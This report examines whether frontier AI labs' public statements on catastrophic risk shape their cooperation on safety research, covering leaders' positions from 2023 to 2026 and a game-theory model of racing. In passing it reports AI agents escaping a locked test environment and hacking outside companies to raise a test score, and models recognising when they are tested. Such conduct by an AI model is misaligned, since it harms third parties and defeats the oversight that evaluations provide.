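# How AI companies' public positions on catastrophic risk affect coordination on safety research

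## The companies, the risk and the kinds of cooperation in question

A handful of companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems. They compete for customers, staff and computing power, but they also cooperate on safety to widely varying degrees. Their leaders disagree in public about whether the technology could cause a catastrophe. Some have warned of human extinction, while others dismiss the idea. This report examines whether these public statements affect how much the companies cooperate.

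### The frontier labs

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which was renamed SpaceXAI in 2026. The category has no precise boundary. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, has experts grade companies' safety practices for its *AI Safety Index*. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies: those five, the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the French company Mistral.

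California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a general model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, counting both the first training run and later adjustments. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. The act is available in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

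Few companies can afford to develop a leading AI system from scratch. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. Having so few companies involved should make agreement easier. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) puts the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. Any agreement among only the leading labs would therefore leave out close competitors.

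### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk here means the chance that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or damage on a comparable scale. The cause could be either people misusing a system or the system's own behaviour.

Biological weapons are the standard example of misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. By July 2026, Casper and Mindermann were warning that other developers were about to release similarly capable models with open weights, which would leave the models without effective protection against misuse.

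Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. According to Bengio and colleagues, this would require a system with the ability to undermine oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity, such as access to cloud computing or a power grid. They judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that AI systems did not yet have the necessary abilities. They also described models that recognised when they were being tested, which makes other safety results harder to trust. Half a year later, Casper and Mindermann called behaviour that undermines human control a major practical challenge for safety testing.

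Experts disagree widely about how likely these outcomes are. Some consider loss of control implausible, while others think human extinction is a serious possibility. California's legal definition of catastrophic risk sets a much lower threshold than extinction. It covers a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving weapons assistance, unsupervised criminal conduct by a model, or a model's escape from control. A company that says it takes "catastrophic risk" seriously may mean harm on this scale or human extinction.

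Outsiders also can't easily check what a lab's leaders say, because much of what the lab knows about training failures and internal test results stays private. A chief executive's warning may therefore reflect inside knowledge, but it may also be advertising. Kahn (2023), in *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety*, noted that some AI experts regarded talk of extinction as a cynical ploy to make current products look powerful and to distract regulators from harms already happening.

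### What safety researchers do

Safety research is technical work that aims to make AI more trustworthy, not just more powerful. Casper and Mindermann divide it into assessing risks, building systems that behave as specified, monitoring and correcting those systems once they are in use, and preparing society for the failures that still occur. Three lines of this work come up often in discussions of cooperation.

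Alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why this is hard. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, which during training had looked the same as learning to collect the coin. Alignment researchers look for training methods that instil the intended goal, and for ways to detect when those methods have failed.

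In dangerous-capability testing, researchers try to find out what harm a model could do before that harm occurs. They might give novices a laboratory planning task, let half of them use the model, and measure how much better that half does. Kahn reported that researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several non-profit organisations published a joint proposal for such tests in May 2023. It listed nine capabilities to look for, including cyberattack, deception and building other AI systems.

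Interpretability means looking inside a model to see how it arrives at its output. If a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose for a medicine, an interpretability researcher would try to find out from the model's internal activity whether it had never learned the right dose or had learned it but gave a different one. This is hard because a model spreads information across billions of adjustable numbers. Bengio and colleagues caution that current methods rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead.

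Some of this work is easier to share than the rest. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully improves both its safety and its value as a product, so a lab that shares the technique gives away something it could sell. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could itself help someone do harm. Interpretability findings probably fall in between, since understanding a model better can also help engineers improve it.

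### Why rivals would cooperate, and why they hold back

The case for cooperation starts from the fact that many labs can use the same safety finding. If one lab discovers how to detect when a model is concealing its abilities, every other lab can apply the method at little extra cost. Casper and Mindermann compare the labs to Boeing and Airbus, which compete hard for orders but collaborate on aviation safety information and standards.

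One company's failure can also harm others. A carelessly released model can help an attacker anywhere, and a single notorious accident could turn the public against the whole industry, including careful firms. Casper and Mindermann conclude that companies have an interest in sharing "certain" safety research even with competitors, but they exclude areas of sensitive intellectual property.

But a lab that delays a release for another month of testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Much of the harm from an unsafe system would also fall on people who never bought it, so the company's own accounts understate the value of safety. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies said each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Game theorists model this as a race, and their predictions depend a good deal on what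 each company believes about the others.

Competition can limit even the exchange of information. In 2023 OpenAI refused to publish basic facts about its model GPT-4, citing largely competitive reasons, and Google said it would become less open about how it built its systems. Kahn found the joint proposal on dangerous-capability tests striking because it appeared just as the labs were telling each other less.

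### Four levels of coordination

Safety coordination means any arrangement in which labs share safety findings, test each other's models, agree on standards or jointly limit their pace of development. These arrangements get harder the more a lab has to give up and the more it has to trust its rivals.

1. Publishing findings. A lab releases a method, a test or a result, and anyone may use it. Nobody has to sign anything, and the lab alone decides what to hold back. The 2023 proposal belongs here.

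2. Testing one another's models. A lab lets a competitor's researchers look for faults in its system. It now has to agree terms of access and confidentiality, and it accepts that a rival may find something embarrassing or learn something useful about the product.

3. Agreeing on standards. Labs settle on common tests, danger thresholds or conditions for release, and each changes its own practice to fit. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, those three companies plan a safety standards body of their own, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Agreements between competitors can also raise problems under antitrust law. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, asked as early as 2023 for legal protection for safety discussions.

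4. Limiting pace together. Each lab slows the growth of its models' capability on condition that the others do the same. A lab that keeps such a bargain while a rival cheats could lose its place at the frontier, so the parties need some way to check on each other. Casper and Mindermann list as a research priority mechanisms built into computer hardware that would let a company prove it was keeping a promise without exposing its secrets. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the world still lacks the tools for deliberate pacing, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

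The order is rough, since a lab gives up less by agreeing to a vague standard that every lab already meets than by publishing a valuable technique. Some exchanges don't fit neatly into any of the four levels, such as when labs privately share findings through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. The scale is still useful because evidence about one level is a weak guide to another; for example, a company's willingness to publish freely doesn't show that it would slow down.

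### What companies say, promise and do

A chief executive who tells an interviewer that AI could kill everyone has taken a position. If the company writes in its published safety policy that it will halt training when a model passes a certain danger threshold, it has made a commitment. Whether the company actually halts training when a model passes that threshold is a matter of conduct.

AI companies' public statements about risk can differ from their conduct. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and their stance on legislation. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came near danger thresholds. Some of the companies made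 the pledge depend on what competitors did. These findings are an expert panel's judgements, and the institute that convened the panel has its own view of how the industry should behave, but anyone can check the finding about pledges by comparing the companies' published policies.

A position may belong to individual employees rather than to their company. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba contributed to the Singapore document, whose opening pages state that everyone took part as an individual. The document shows that researchers at rival labs can agree on what needs studying, but it doesn't commit their employers to fund the studies.

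A large developer's published framework for managing catastrophic risk is no longer a purely voluntary commitment in California. The California Act, in AGORA's copy, requires the developer to publish a framework and comply with it. The Act also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The company still writes most of the framework's content, however, and may change it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

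### How a statement could change anything

The causal question is whether there would have been less cooperation, or more, at any of the four levels if a lab's leaders had said nothing about catastrophic risk, or had said the opposite of what they did say. Their statements could have affected cooperation in several ways.

Rivals are the most direct audience for a lab's public warnings. A lab that would slow down if others did needs some reason to believe they would, and a public warning may provide one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. In the technical sense, common knowledge is something everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. But the same warning could lead rivals to speed up if they take it as a sign that a powerful new system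 is close.

Companies' public positions also affect their employees, who may choose an employer for its stated views, press it to live up to them, or leave when it does not. Employees also influence those positions. The list of signatories shows how hard it is to separate the two directions of influence, since it includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division alongside more than a thousand other staff.

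Outside researchers depend on labs for access to models and data. A company that has publicly called the danger serious may find it awkward to refuse them, while one that calls it imaginary can cite that view as a reason to refuse. Governments may also respond to warnings with laws, funding or antitrust exemptions, which would make cooperation compulsory or at least legally safer. Government action is slower and less direct, but it does not require the labs to trust one another.

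If warnings and cooperation rise together, that doesn't show that the warnings caused the cooperation, since both may have a third cause. After a serious accident, leaders would probably speak more gravely and labs would probably share more, even if the leaders' words influenced no one. Advances in capability can have the same effect. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, a staff statement, wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on 12 September 2026 the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. The staff statement may have helped bring about those endorsements, or both groups may have been reacting to the same models.

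Regulation is a third cause. The Future of Life Institute noted that five labs published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Someone who looked only at speeches and frameworks could easily credit the speeches with changes that the deadlines caused. The most informative cases are therefore those where a lab's public position changed and little else did, or where labs facing the same events and laws said different things and then behaved differently.

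## What company leaders have said about catastrophic risk, 2023 to August 2026

In 2023, the heads of three rival AI labs signed the same warning about catastrophic risk. Since then, several company leaders have changed their public position on it, some more than once.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as executives from Microsoft and Google. It adds that leaders from Meta had not signed.

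The lab leaders who signed the sentence in the spring of 2023 publicly endorsed a description of the danger without committing to any action. A letter published two months earlier had called for a six-month pause in AI development. Elon Musk signed that letter, but TIME noted that the most powerful people at the AI companies did not. They may have had good reasons, since many critics thought a pause implausible.

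The May statement was meant partly to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, according to its accompanying text. Three years later, John Schulman gave the same reason for signing the staff statement on pacing.

### OpenAI

Eight days before the extinction statement, Altman and two of his co-founders made more specific proposals in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They were writing about future systems far more capable than people, and named existential risk as a reason to act early. They suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. They also proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the largest projects and restrict what they release. Companies and open-source projects working below a high threshold would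 be exempt from such rules. They rejected stopping development altogether, arguing that these systems get cheaper to build every year and the number of builders keeps rising, so a ban would need something like global surveillance.

Altman's tone softened over the next two years. In 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us" and urged senators to introduce federal licensing and outside audits. In May 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. In his essay "The Gentle Singularity", published that year, he predicted that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable". The Future of Life Institute has collected his remarks by date.

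The company's written position did not soften as much. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic". It wanted frontier labs to agree on safety principles, share safety research and find ways to reduce racing. It also raised the question of whether the field should slow down as it approaches recursive self-improvement, when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. For AI at roughly the level of late 2025, however, it wanted hardly any new regulation. The two views are compatible, but together they place the danger in future systems and would add almost no restrictions on the products then on sale.

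Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, returned to the idea of an international organisation in *Built for broad benefit* (8 June 2026). They wanted it to be able to slow frontier development when necessary. They said competition made such an organisation necessary, because commercial and national incentives "are hard to escape". The first of OpenAI's three goals in the essay is to build an automated AI researcher. They defend this goal by arguing that alignment is a hard research problem and that people will need AI help to solve it in time. A sceptic could answer that OpenAI is therefore building the technology that might make a slowdown necessary.

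On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Altman said afterwards on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare. In late July he told reporters that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the staff statement.

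### Anthropic

Amodei has warned more steadily than any other head of a frontier lab. In 2023 he told Congress that AI could make it possible to create biological weapons within two or three years. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the world was considerably closer to real danger than it had been in 2023, but that none of his concerns was certain, or even necessarily likely. He wanted only limited rules at that point, and stronger ones later if the evidence supported them.

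In the essay, Amodei begins his advice on how to discuss risk by warning against "doomerism", meaning the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI. He writes that sensationalist voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that they demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it, provoking a backlash that left the subject politically polarised.

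Some safety researchers thought this unfair, saying the label conflates a style of talking with an estimate of probability. A person can conclude by sober argument that the risk is very high, and some who work on the problem put the chance that misaligned AI takes over at around 40%. They reason that current training methods may not control systems vastly more capable than people, and that such systems could arrive quickly once AI does most AI research. They add that criticising the least sensible people who hold a view does not refute it. In Amodei's defence, he credits many people in the same passage with having thought about AI risk in an "analytic and sober way" for years, and a 40% estimate is not a belief in inevitable doom. But "doomer" is already a common insult for anyone with a high estimate, and a chief executive who uses a similar word can't control how broadly readers apply it.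 His wording might put off outside researchers whose help his company needs.

Anthropic's position hardened in June 2026. On 4 June the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm for such questions, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement. It reported that the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May, and that the length of task AI models can reliably finish alone had been doubling about every four months. The essay considered three possible futures: progress stalls, AI speeds up research while people still choose its direction, or AI systems build their own successors. It judged the second most likely on present evidence. In the third, the essay said, small faults in a model's goals might compound from one generation to the next until people lost control.

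The essay then made a conditional offer. If systems existed for checking what other developers were doing, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic listed what a meaningful pause would need:

- several well-funded labs, in more than one country, stopping under the same conditions
- a way for each to verify that the others had stopped
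- agreement on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Verification is the hardest part, because a lab can hide a training run far more easily than a country can hide a missile silo, and anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. The essay says that one lab could pause immediately on its own, but that this would accomplish much less because it would only change which company was ahead.

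The offer is weaker than a commitment. Anthropic says what it expects it would do, and the offer depends on checking systems that do not exist, so it does not currently oblige the company to do anything. Anthropic did promise to research such systems and to bring other companies and policymakers together to discuss them. It also told rivals which conditions they would have to meet, which none of Amodei's general warnings had done.

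Later that month, Amodei called for binding law in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2025 Anthropic had supported transparency rules such as California's SB 53, but Amodei now argued that the risks had become clear enough to justify going further. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose ability to find security flaws had alarmed governments. He proposed that a qualified outside body test every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of any model that failed, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. He thought even stricter measures might soon become necessary, but declined to ask for them yet.

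### Google DeepMind

Hassabis has acknowledged the risk throughout, and he has explained it mainly by competition. In February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris, he said that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep the technology safe. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) also reported his view that rules work only if most nations agree to them, which he thought was getting harder. At the same summit, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of DeepMind's parent company Google, said that "the biggest risk could be missing out". An outsider would have heard two different positions from Google that week, and a rival lab would probably have given more weight to Pichai's, since he controls the budget.

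Hassabis and Amodei appeared together at Davos in January 2026. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei said that something may go wrong if everyone races so fast that there are no guardrails. Hassabis added that AI systems that improve themselves without a person involved would carry their own risks. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* noted that both men rejected the most extreme "doomer" scenarios but accepted that the risks were real.

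In July 2026 Hassabis published an essay on AI. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on the essay, describes its main request as a standards body for frontier AI within the US government. He compared this body to FINRA, the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Soon afterwards he stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman, as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported on 5 August. His statements since then may not reflect the lab's position, because other people now run it from day to day.

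### Meta

For years, the best-known case against worrying about catastrophic risk came from Meta. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, called fears of an existential threat "complete B.S." in 2024. He argued that worry about superintelligence was premature because nobody had even the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. Mark Zuckerberg was less absolute. In an interview that year, he said that concern about biological weapons made sense, but he called deception by AI systems one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and preferred to focus on harms visible at the time.

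Mark Zuckerberg changed his position in July 2025 with a new statement on superintelligence. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, interpreted the statement as a sign that Meta might publish fewer of its models. Until then Meta had been the leading American company releasing models for anyone to download, so the change suggested that Zuckerberg took at least some of the risks seriously enough to alter the business.

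The fullest account of Zuckerberg's view is *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words that he signed and Meta published on 10 August 2026. The essay says it is surprising that so much talk from AI developers is "filled with doom", but it has a section on existential risk and concedes that AI might gain enough control to put humanity in peril. Zuckerberg argues that because people disagree about values, a single superintelligence would have to favour some people over others, however well its makers had aligned it. If many people have equally capable systems, he argues, those systems check one another. In his example, if only one person had a superhuman lawyer, that person would win unjustly, but if everybody had one, the courts would work better than they do now. He concludes that the most dangerous course is for a few labs to train powerful models and keep them to themselves.

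Zuckerberg applies the same view to self-improving AI, where it is hardest to defend. He accepts that a system able to improve its own efficiency a hundredfold could come to outweigh everyone else's systems combined, and that a lab which refuses to let its AI improve itself will fall behind. He proposes that several labs reach that stage together and reserve most of their computing power for ordinary people's goals. If a self-improving system showed signs of harmful behaviour, he says, labs should "coordinate and adjust appropriately". He warns much more firmly against any policy that delays American releases "even by a month", though he offers to share unfinished models with the government so that it can repair weaknesses early.

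Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* objected that the essay never explains what would happen after a harm that leaves no time to respond, such as an engineered pandemic. The objection is serious. Spreading a capability widely helps if defenders can use it as quickly as attackers. That may be true of software, where a fix can reach millions of machines in a day, but vaccines take longer. Zuckerberg's answer is to control physical materials, speed up the approval of new treatments and change course if harmful cases begin to appear.

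In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Zuckerberg said he worried more about centralisation than about "any of the specific risks others are talking about". Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay came only days after a Meta model had hacked another company. OpenAI and Meta had suffered similar accidents within weeks of each other, but Altman began to talk about pacing while Zuckerberg argued against delay. Other differences between the companies could explain this, including their place in the race and how much they gain from releasing models openly.

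### Musk, the Chinese developers and DeepSeek's silence

Elon Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI. In September 2023 he told senators there was "some chance – above zero – that AI will kill us all", and in 2024 he put the chance of AI going bad at 10 to 20%. By late 2025 he sounded more resigned, saying that AI would be in charge in the long run. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI says nothing about extreme risks in its corporate communications, although two of its co-founders signed the 2023 statement.

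Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public. The institute, citing Reuters, records that Beijing instructed the company not to deal with the media without approval, so his silence is very poor evidence of what he believes. Two DeepSeek employees spoke publicly in the autumn of 2025. The head of AI governance discussed ethical guardrails at a conference, and a researcher, Chen Deli, said he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society because it would eventually take over people's work. In October 2025 the chief executive of Z.ai, another Chinese company, signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

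### Five kinds of response

Company leaders have responded to catastrophic risk in five ways. Some warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. Some accept the danger but call it manageable, and others accept it but say competition prevents them from reducing it alone. A few dismiss the danger, and some say nothing about it. These responses overlap, so the table gives the dominant one at each time.

| Leader | Earlier response | Later response | When it changed |
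|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Accepts and warns (2023) | Accepts and warns, and says a lone pause would achieve little | June 2026 |
| Altman, OpenAI | Accepts and warns (2023) | Calls it manageable, then blames competition and asks for pacing | 2025, then June and July 2026 |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Accepts and warns (2023) | Accepts and blames competition | By February 2025 |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | Largely dismisses the extreme risks (2024) | Accepts but calls it manageable | July 2025, more fully in August 2026 |
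| LeCun, at Meta | Dismisses (2023) | Dismisses | No change while at Meta |
| Musk, xAI | Accepts and warns (2014) | Accepts, with more resignation | Late 2025 |
| Liang, DeepSeek | Says nothing | Says nothing, though two employees have spoken | No change |

Altman's record is the most useful for studying why leaders change their positions. He sounded reassuring in 2025, when, as Amodei observed, the focus of AI politics had shifted from risk to opportunity. He began talking about slowing down again in June 2026, after Anthropic had disclosed its model's hacking ability and four days after Anthropic raised the possibility of a pause. He made his most direct remarks after OpenAI's own agents escaped. The political shift, the advance in capability, Anthropic's statement and the escape all happened within about a year, so it isn't possible to tell from the dates alone which of them caused him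 to change.

By August 2026, almost no leaders of frontier labs dismissed catastrophic risk outright. Zuckerberg still disagreed with the others about the remedy. He favored releasing AI widely and quickly, which conflicts with pacing. Two leaders may therefore both say they take existential risk seriously and still find no agreement that both would accept.

### How the Future of Life Institute codes the statements

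Many of the older quotations come from an indicator that the Future of Life Institute compiles for its *AI Safety Index*. For each company, the institute gathers remarks from interviews, testimony, blog posts and news reports, links to the sources, and lists which leaders signed the 2023 statement. It then describes how often each company communicates extreme risks: Anthropic "regularly", OpenAI "sometimes", Meta "rarely", and DeepSeek's leadership not at all. The institute treats a company's official communications separately from its leaders' remarks, which is how it identifies the difference between Hassabis and Pichai.

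The indicator is good at showing changes of tone in people who speak often, but it gives no counts, so readers can't tell how many cheerful statements Altman made for each grave one. Nor can they tell how the institute chose the quotations. The institute also interprets extreme risk loosely. It lists Amodei's forecast that AI may eliminate half of entry-level office jobs among his warnings. It says DeepSeek's staff are engaging more with existential risk, but the remarks it cites as evidence are about employment and ethical guardrails. The prohibition statement that Z.ai's chief executive signed was the institute's own, so the institute was recording support for its own campaign.

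The entries end in November 2025 and leave out some influential people. There are none for Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells chips to many of the competing labs, or for Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the extinction statement, but his signature doesn't show what Nadella thinks. The indicator records what leaders said in public, and observers disagree about whether they believed it.

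### Why leaders warn about their own products

One explanation is that company leaders believe their own warnings. The best evidence is that some of them gave the warning before they had AI products to sell. Musk spoke of an existential threat in 2014. In 2015, seven years before ChatGPT's release, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, according to Platformer. These early statements don't prove that the speakers still believe this now that they have fortunes at stake, but they make it hard to argue that marketing departments invented the idea.

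Another explanation is that the warnings are marketing, because a frightening product sounds like a powerful one. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would call Amodei's June proposals a marketing ploy, and the Institute's essay does work as an advertisement, since it is full of figures about how much work Claude can do. But the essay also casts doubt on several of those figures. It reports that engineers were merging eight times as much code as in 2024, then says that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, which an advertiser would have little reason to add. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the essay, which seems a fair reading. Amodei also rejects the common industry advice that AI needs better marketing,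 writing that people worry because the risks are real.

The third suspicion is regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to keep competitors out. Large labs can afford mandatory tests more easily than small ones. But both OpenAI's 2023 proposal and Amodei's 2026 proposal apply only above a high threshold, so they would exempt most start-ups and apply first to the companies proposing them. The firms with the most reason to complain would be those close behind the leaders, especially any that release their models openly. Altman's record doesn't fit this suspicion well. If he supported licensing in 2023 to lock in OpenAI's lead, he had no obvious reason to oppose government approval in 2025, when he had more competitors. His record looks more like a preference for rules that are still some way off. TIME noted in May 2023 that he was calling for global regulation while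 resisting the European Union's actual proposals.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued in remarks reposted by Willison (2026) that Anthropic's conduct is better evidence of its motives than its wording. He said a lab that really wanted to slow recursive self-improvement would stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. The frontier would then stop advancing, and no lab would gain a dangerous advantage. In his view, Anthropic had instead used its best model for that research and obstructed others who tried to do the same. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself and was accusing the company of inconsistency. Anthropic's stated reply to proposals of this kind is that if one lab pauses alone, another will just take the lead. That argument could be sound or merely convenient, and either a sincere or an insincere company could make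 it.

OpenAI has accepted some delays to its own work. It paused training after its agents escaped, and in August 2026 it halted internal work with its new model Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, as Platformer reported. These steps are only moderate evidence that its leaders believe in catastrophic risk, because its software had just broken into two other businesses, which gave it legal and commercial reasons to act anyway.

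Reassuring statements can also be self-interested. Platformer columnist Casey Newton found that Zuckerberg's policy requests matched Meta's business interests. Zuckerberg asked for faster construction of data centres, fewer limits on training data, and legal protection for distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but readers can check his claim against Zuckerberg's essay.

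Unlike the commentators, a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know only whether Anthropic would stop if the conditions in its offer were met. Amodei could be sincere and still find that investors or a government would not let him stop. He could also have made the offer partly for show and keep it because breaking it in public would be too damaging.

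## What game theory predicts about public warnings

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Applied to AI labs, it can show when a leader's statement gives a rival a reason to behave differently and when a sensible rival would ignore it. Modelers invent the numbers in these models, so the important result is how the answer changes when the numbers change.

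### A race between two labs

Suppose two labs each choose to be cautious or fast. A cautious lab tests every model thoroughly before training a stronger one. The payoffs measure whatever the labs want, including profit and influence over the technology. Before counting any danger, two cautious labs get 3 each. Two fast labs get 2 each, because they spend more on the race and neither gets ahead. If only one lab is fast, it gets 4 and the cautious lab gets 0.

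Each fast lab also creates some chance of a catastrophe that would harm both labs. Let *d* be each lab's expected loss from one fast lab, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. If both labs are fast, each has an expected loss of 2*d*. The table gives one lab's result in each case.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is cautious | 3 | 0 − *d* |
| Lab is fast | 4 − *d* | 2 − 2*d* |

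Against a cautious rival, a lab gains 1 by going fast and adds *d* to its expected losses. Against a fast rival it gains 2, because it no longer falls behind, and again adds *d*. The result depends on the size of *d*:

- If *d* is below 1, speed pays whatever the rival does. Both labs go fast and get 2 − 2*d* each, although mutual caution would have given them 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- If *d* is between 1 and 2, a lab does best by matching its rival. It prefers caution, but only if it expects caution in return. This is an assurance game.
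- If *d* is above 2, caution is best whatever the rival does.

In the assurance game, a lab has to guess what its rival will do. Let *q* be the probability it gives to the rival being cautious. Going fast then gains 1 with probability *q* and 2 with probability 1 − *q*, for an average of 2 − *q*. Caution is at least as good when *d* is at least 2 − *q*, which means *q* must be at least 2 − *d*. When *d* is 1.5, a lab should be cautious if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to be cautious too. When *d* is 1.9, a 10% chance is enough.

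A public position can therefore affect a rival in two ways. It can change *d* by persuading the rival that the danger is larger or smaller than it thought, or it can change *q* by changing what the rival expects the speaker to do. A speech about engineered pandemics might raise *d* without changing *q*.

The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* objected to slowing down alone, and Anthropic had offered to slow down if others verifiably did. If they meant it, they were describing an assurance game rather than "the classic prisoner's dilemma", as Axios called the labs' situation in July 2026. The difference matters because in a prisoner's dilemma a lab does best by racing whatever the value of *q*, even if it knows its rivals will slow down, so no promise could help. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes the prisoner's dilemma, arguing that it follows only if one already accepts the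 case for racing, and that this case underestimates the risks.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) challenges the idea that a large enough danger would restrain the labs at all. It argues that if a catastrophe would hurt everyone regardless of who caused it, the loss cancels out when a lab compares its options. This is partly true in the game above, where a lab suffers the damage from its rival's speed whatever it does. But the danger the lab itself adds does not cancel out, because two fast labs are twice as dangerous as one.

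Suppose instead that one fast lab creates as much danger as two. Caution is then the better choice only when *q* is at least 2 ÷ (1 + *d*). At *d* = 1.5, the threshold rises from 50% to 80%. If the rival is certain to race, caution is never the best reply, however large the loss. On that assumption, frightening a lab does little to make it cautious unless it also has reason to trust its rival.

### When one lab dismisses the danger

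The labs may also disagree about *d*. If one puts it at 0.5 and the other at 1.5, the unworried lab goes fast whatever its rival does, because its *d* is below 1. The worried lab would be cautious if its rival were, but it can see that its rival won't be, so its *q* is zero, short of the 50% it needs. It gets −1.5 if it stays cautious and −1 if it goes fast, so it goes fast too, even though by its own estimate this helps to double the danger.

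The worried lab responds to what it believes about its rival, so a dismissal can have this effect even if it is insincere. Two labs that privately put *d* at 1.5 could race because one told investors there was nothing to fear. A statement about the remedy can matter more than one about the danger. Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay included both, and a rival estimating *q* would probably learn more from his opposition to delays than from what he said about the danger.

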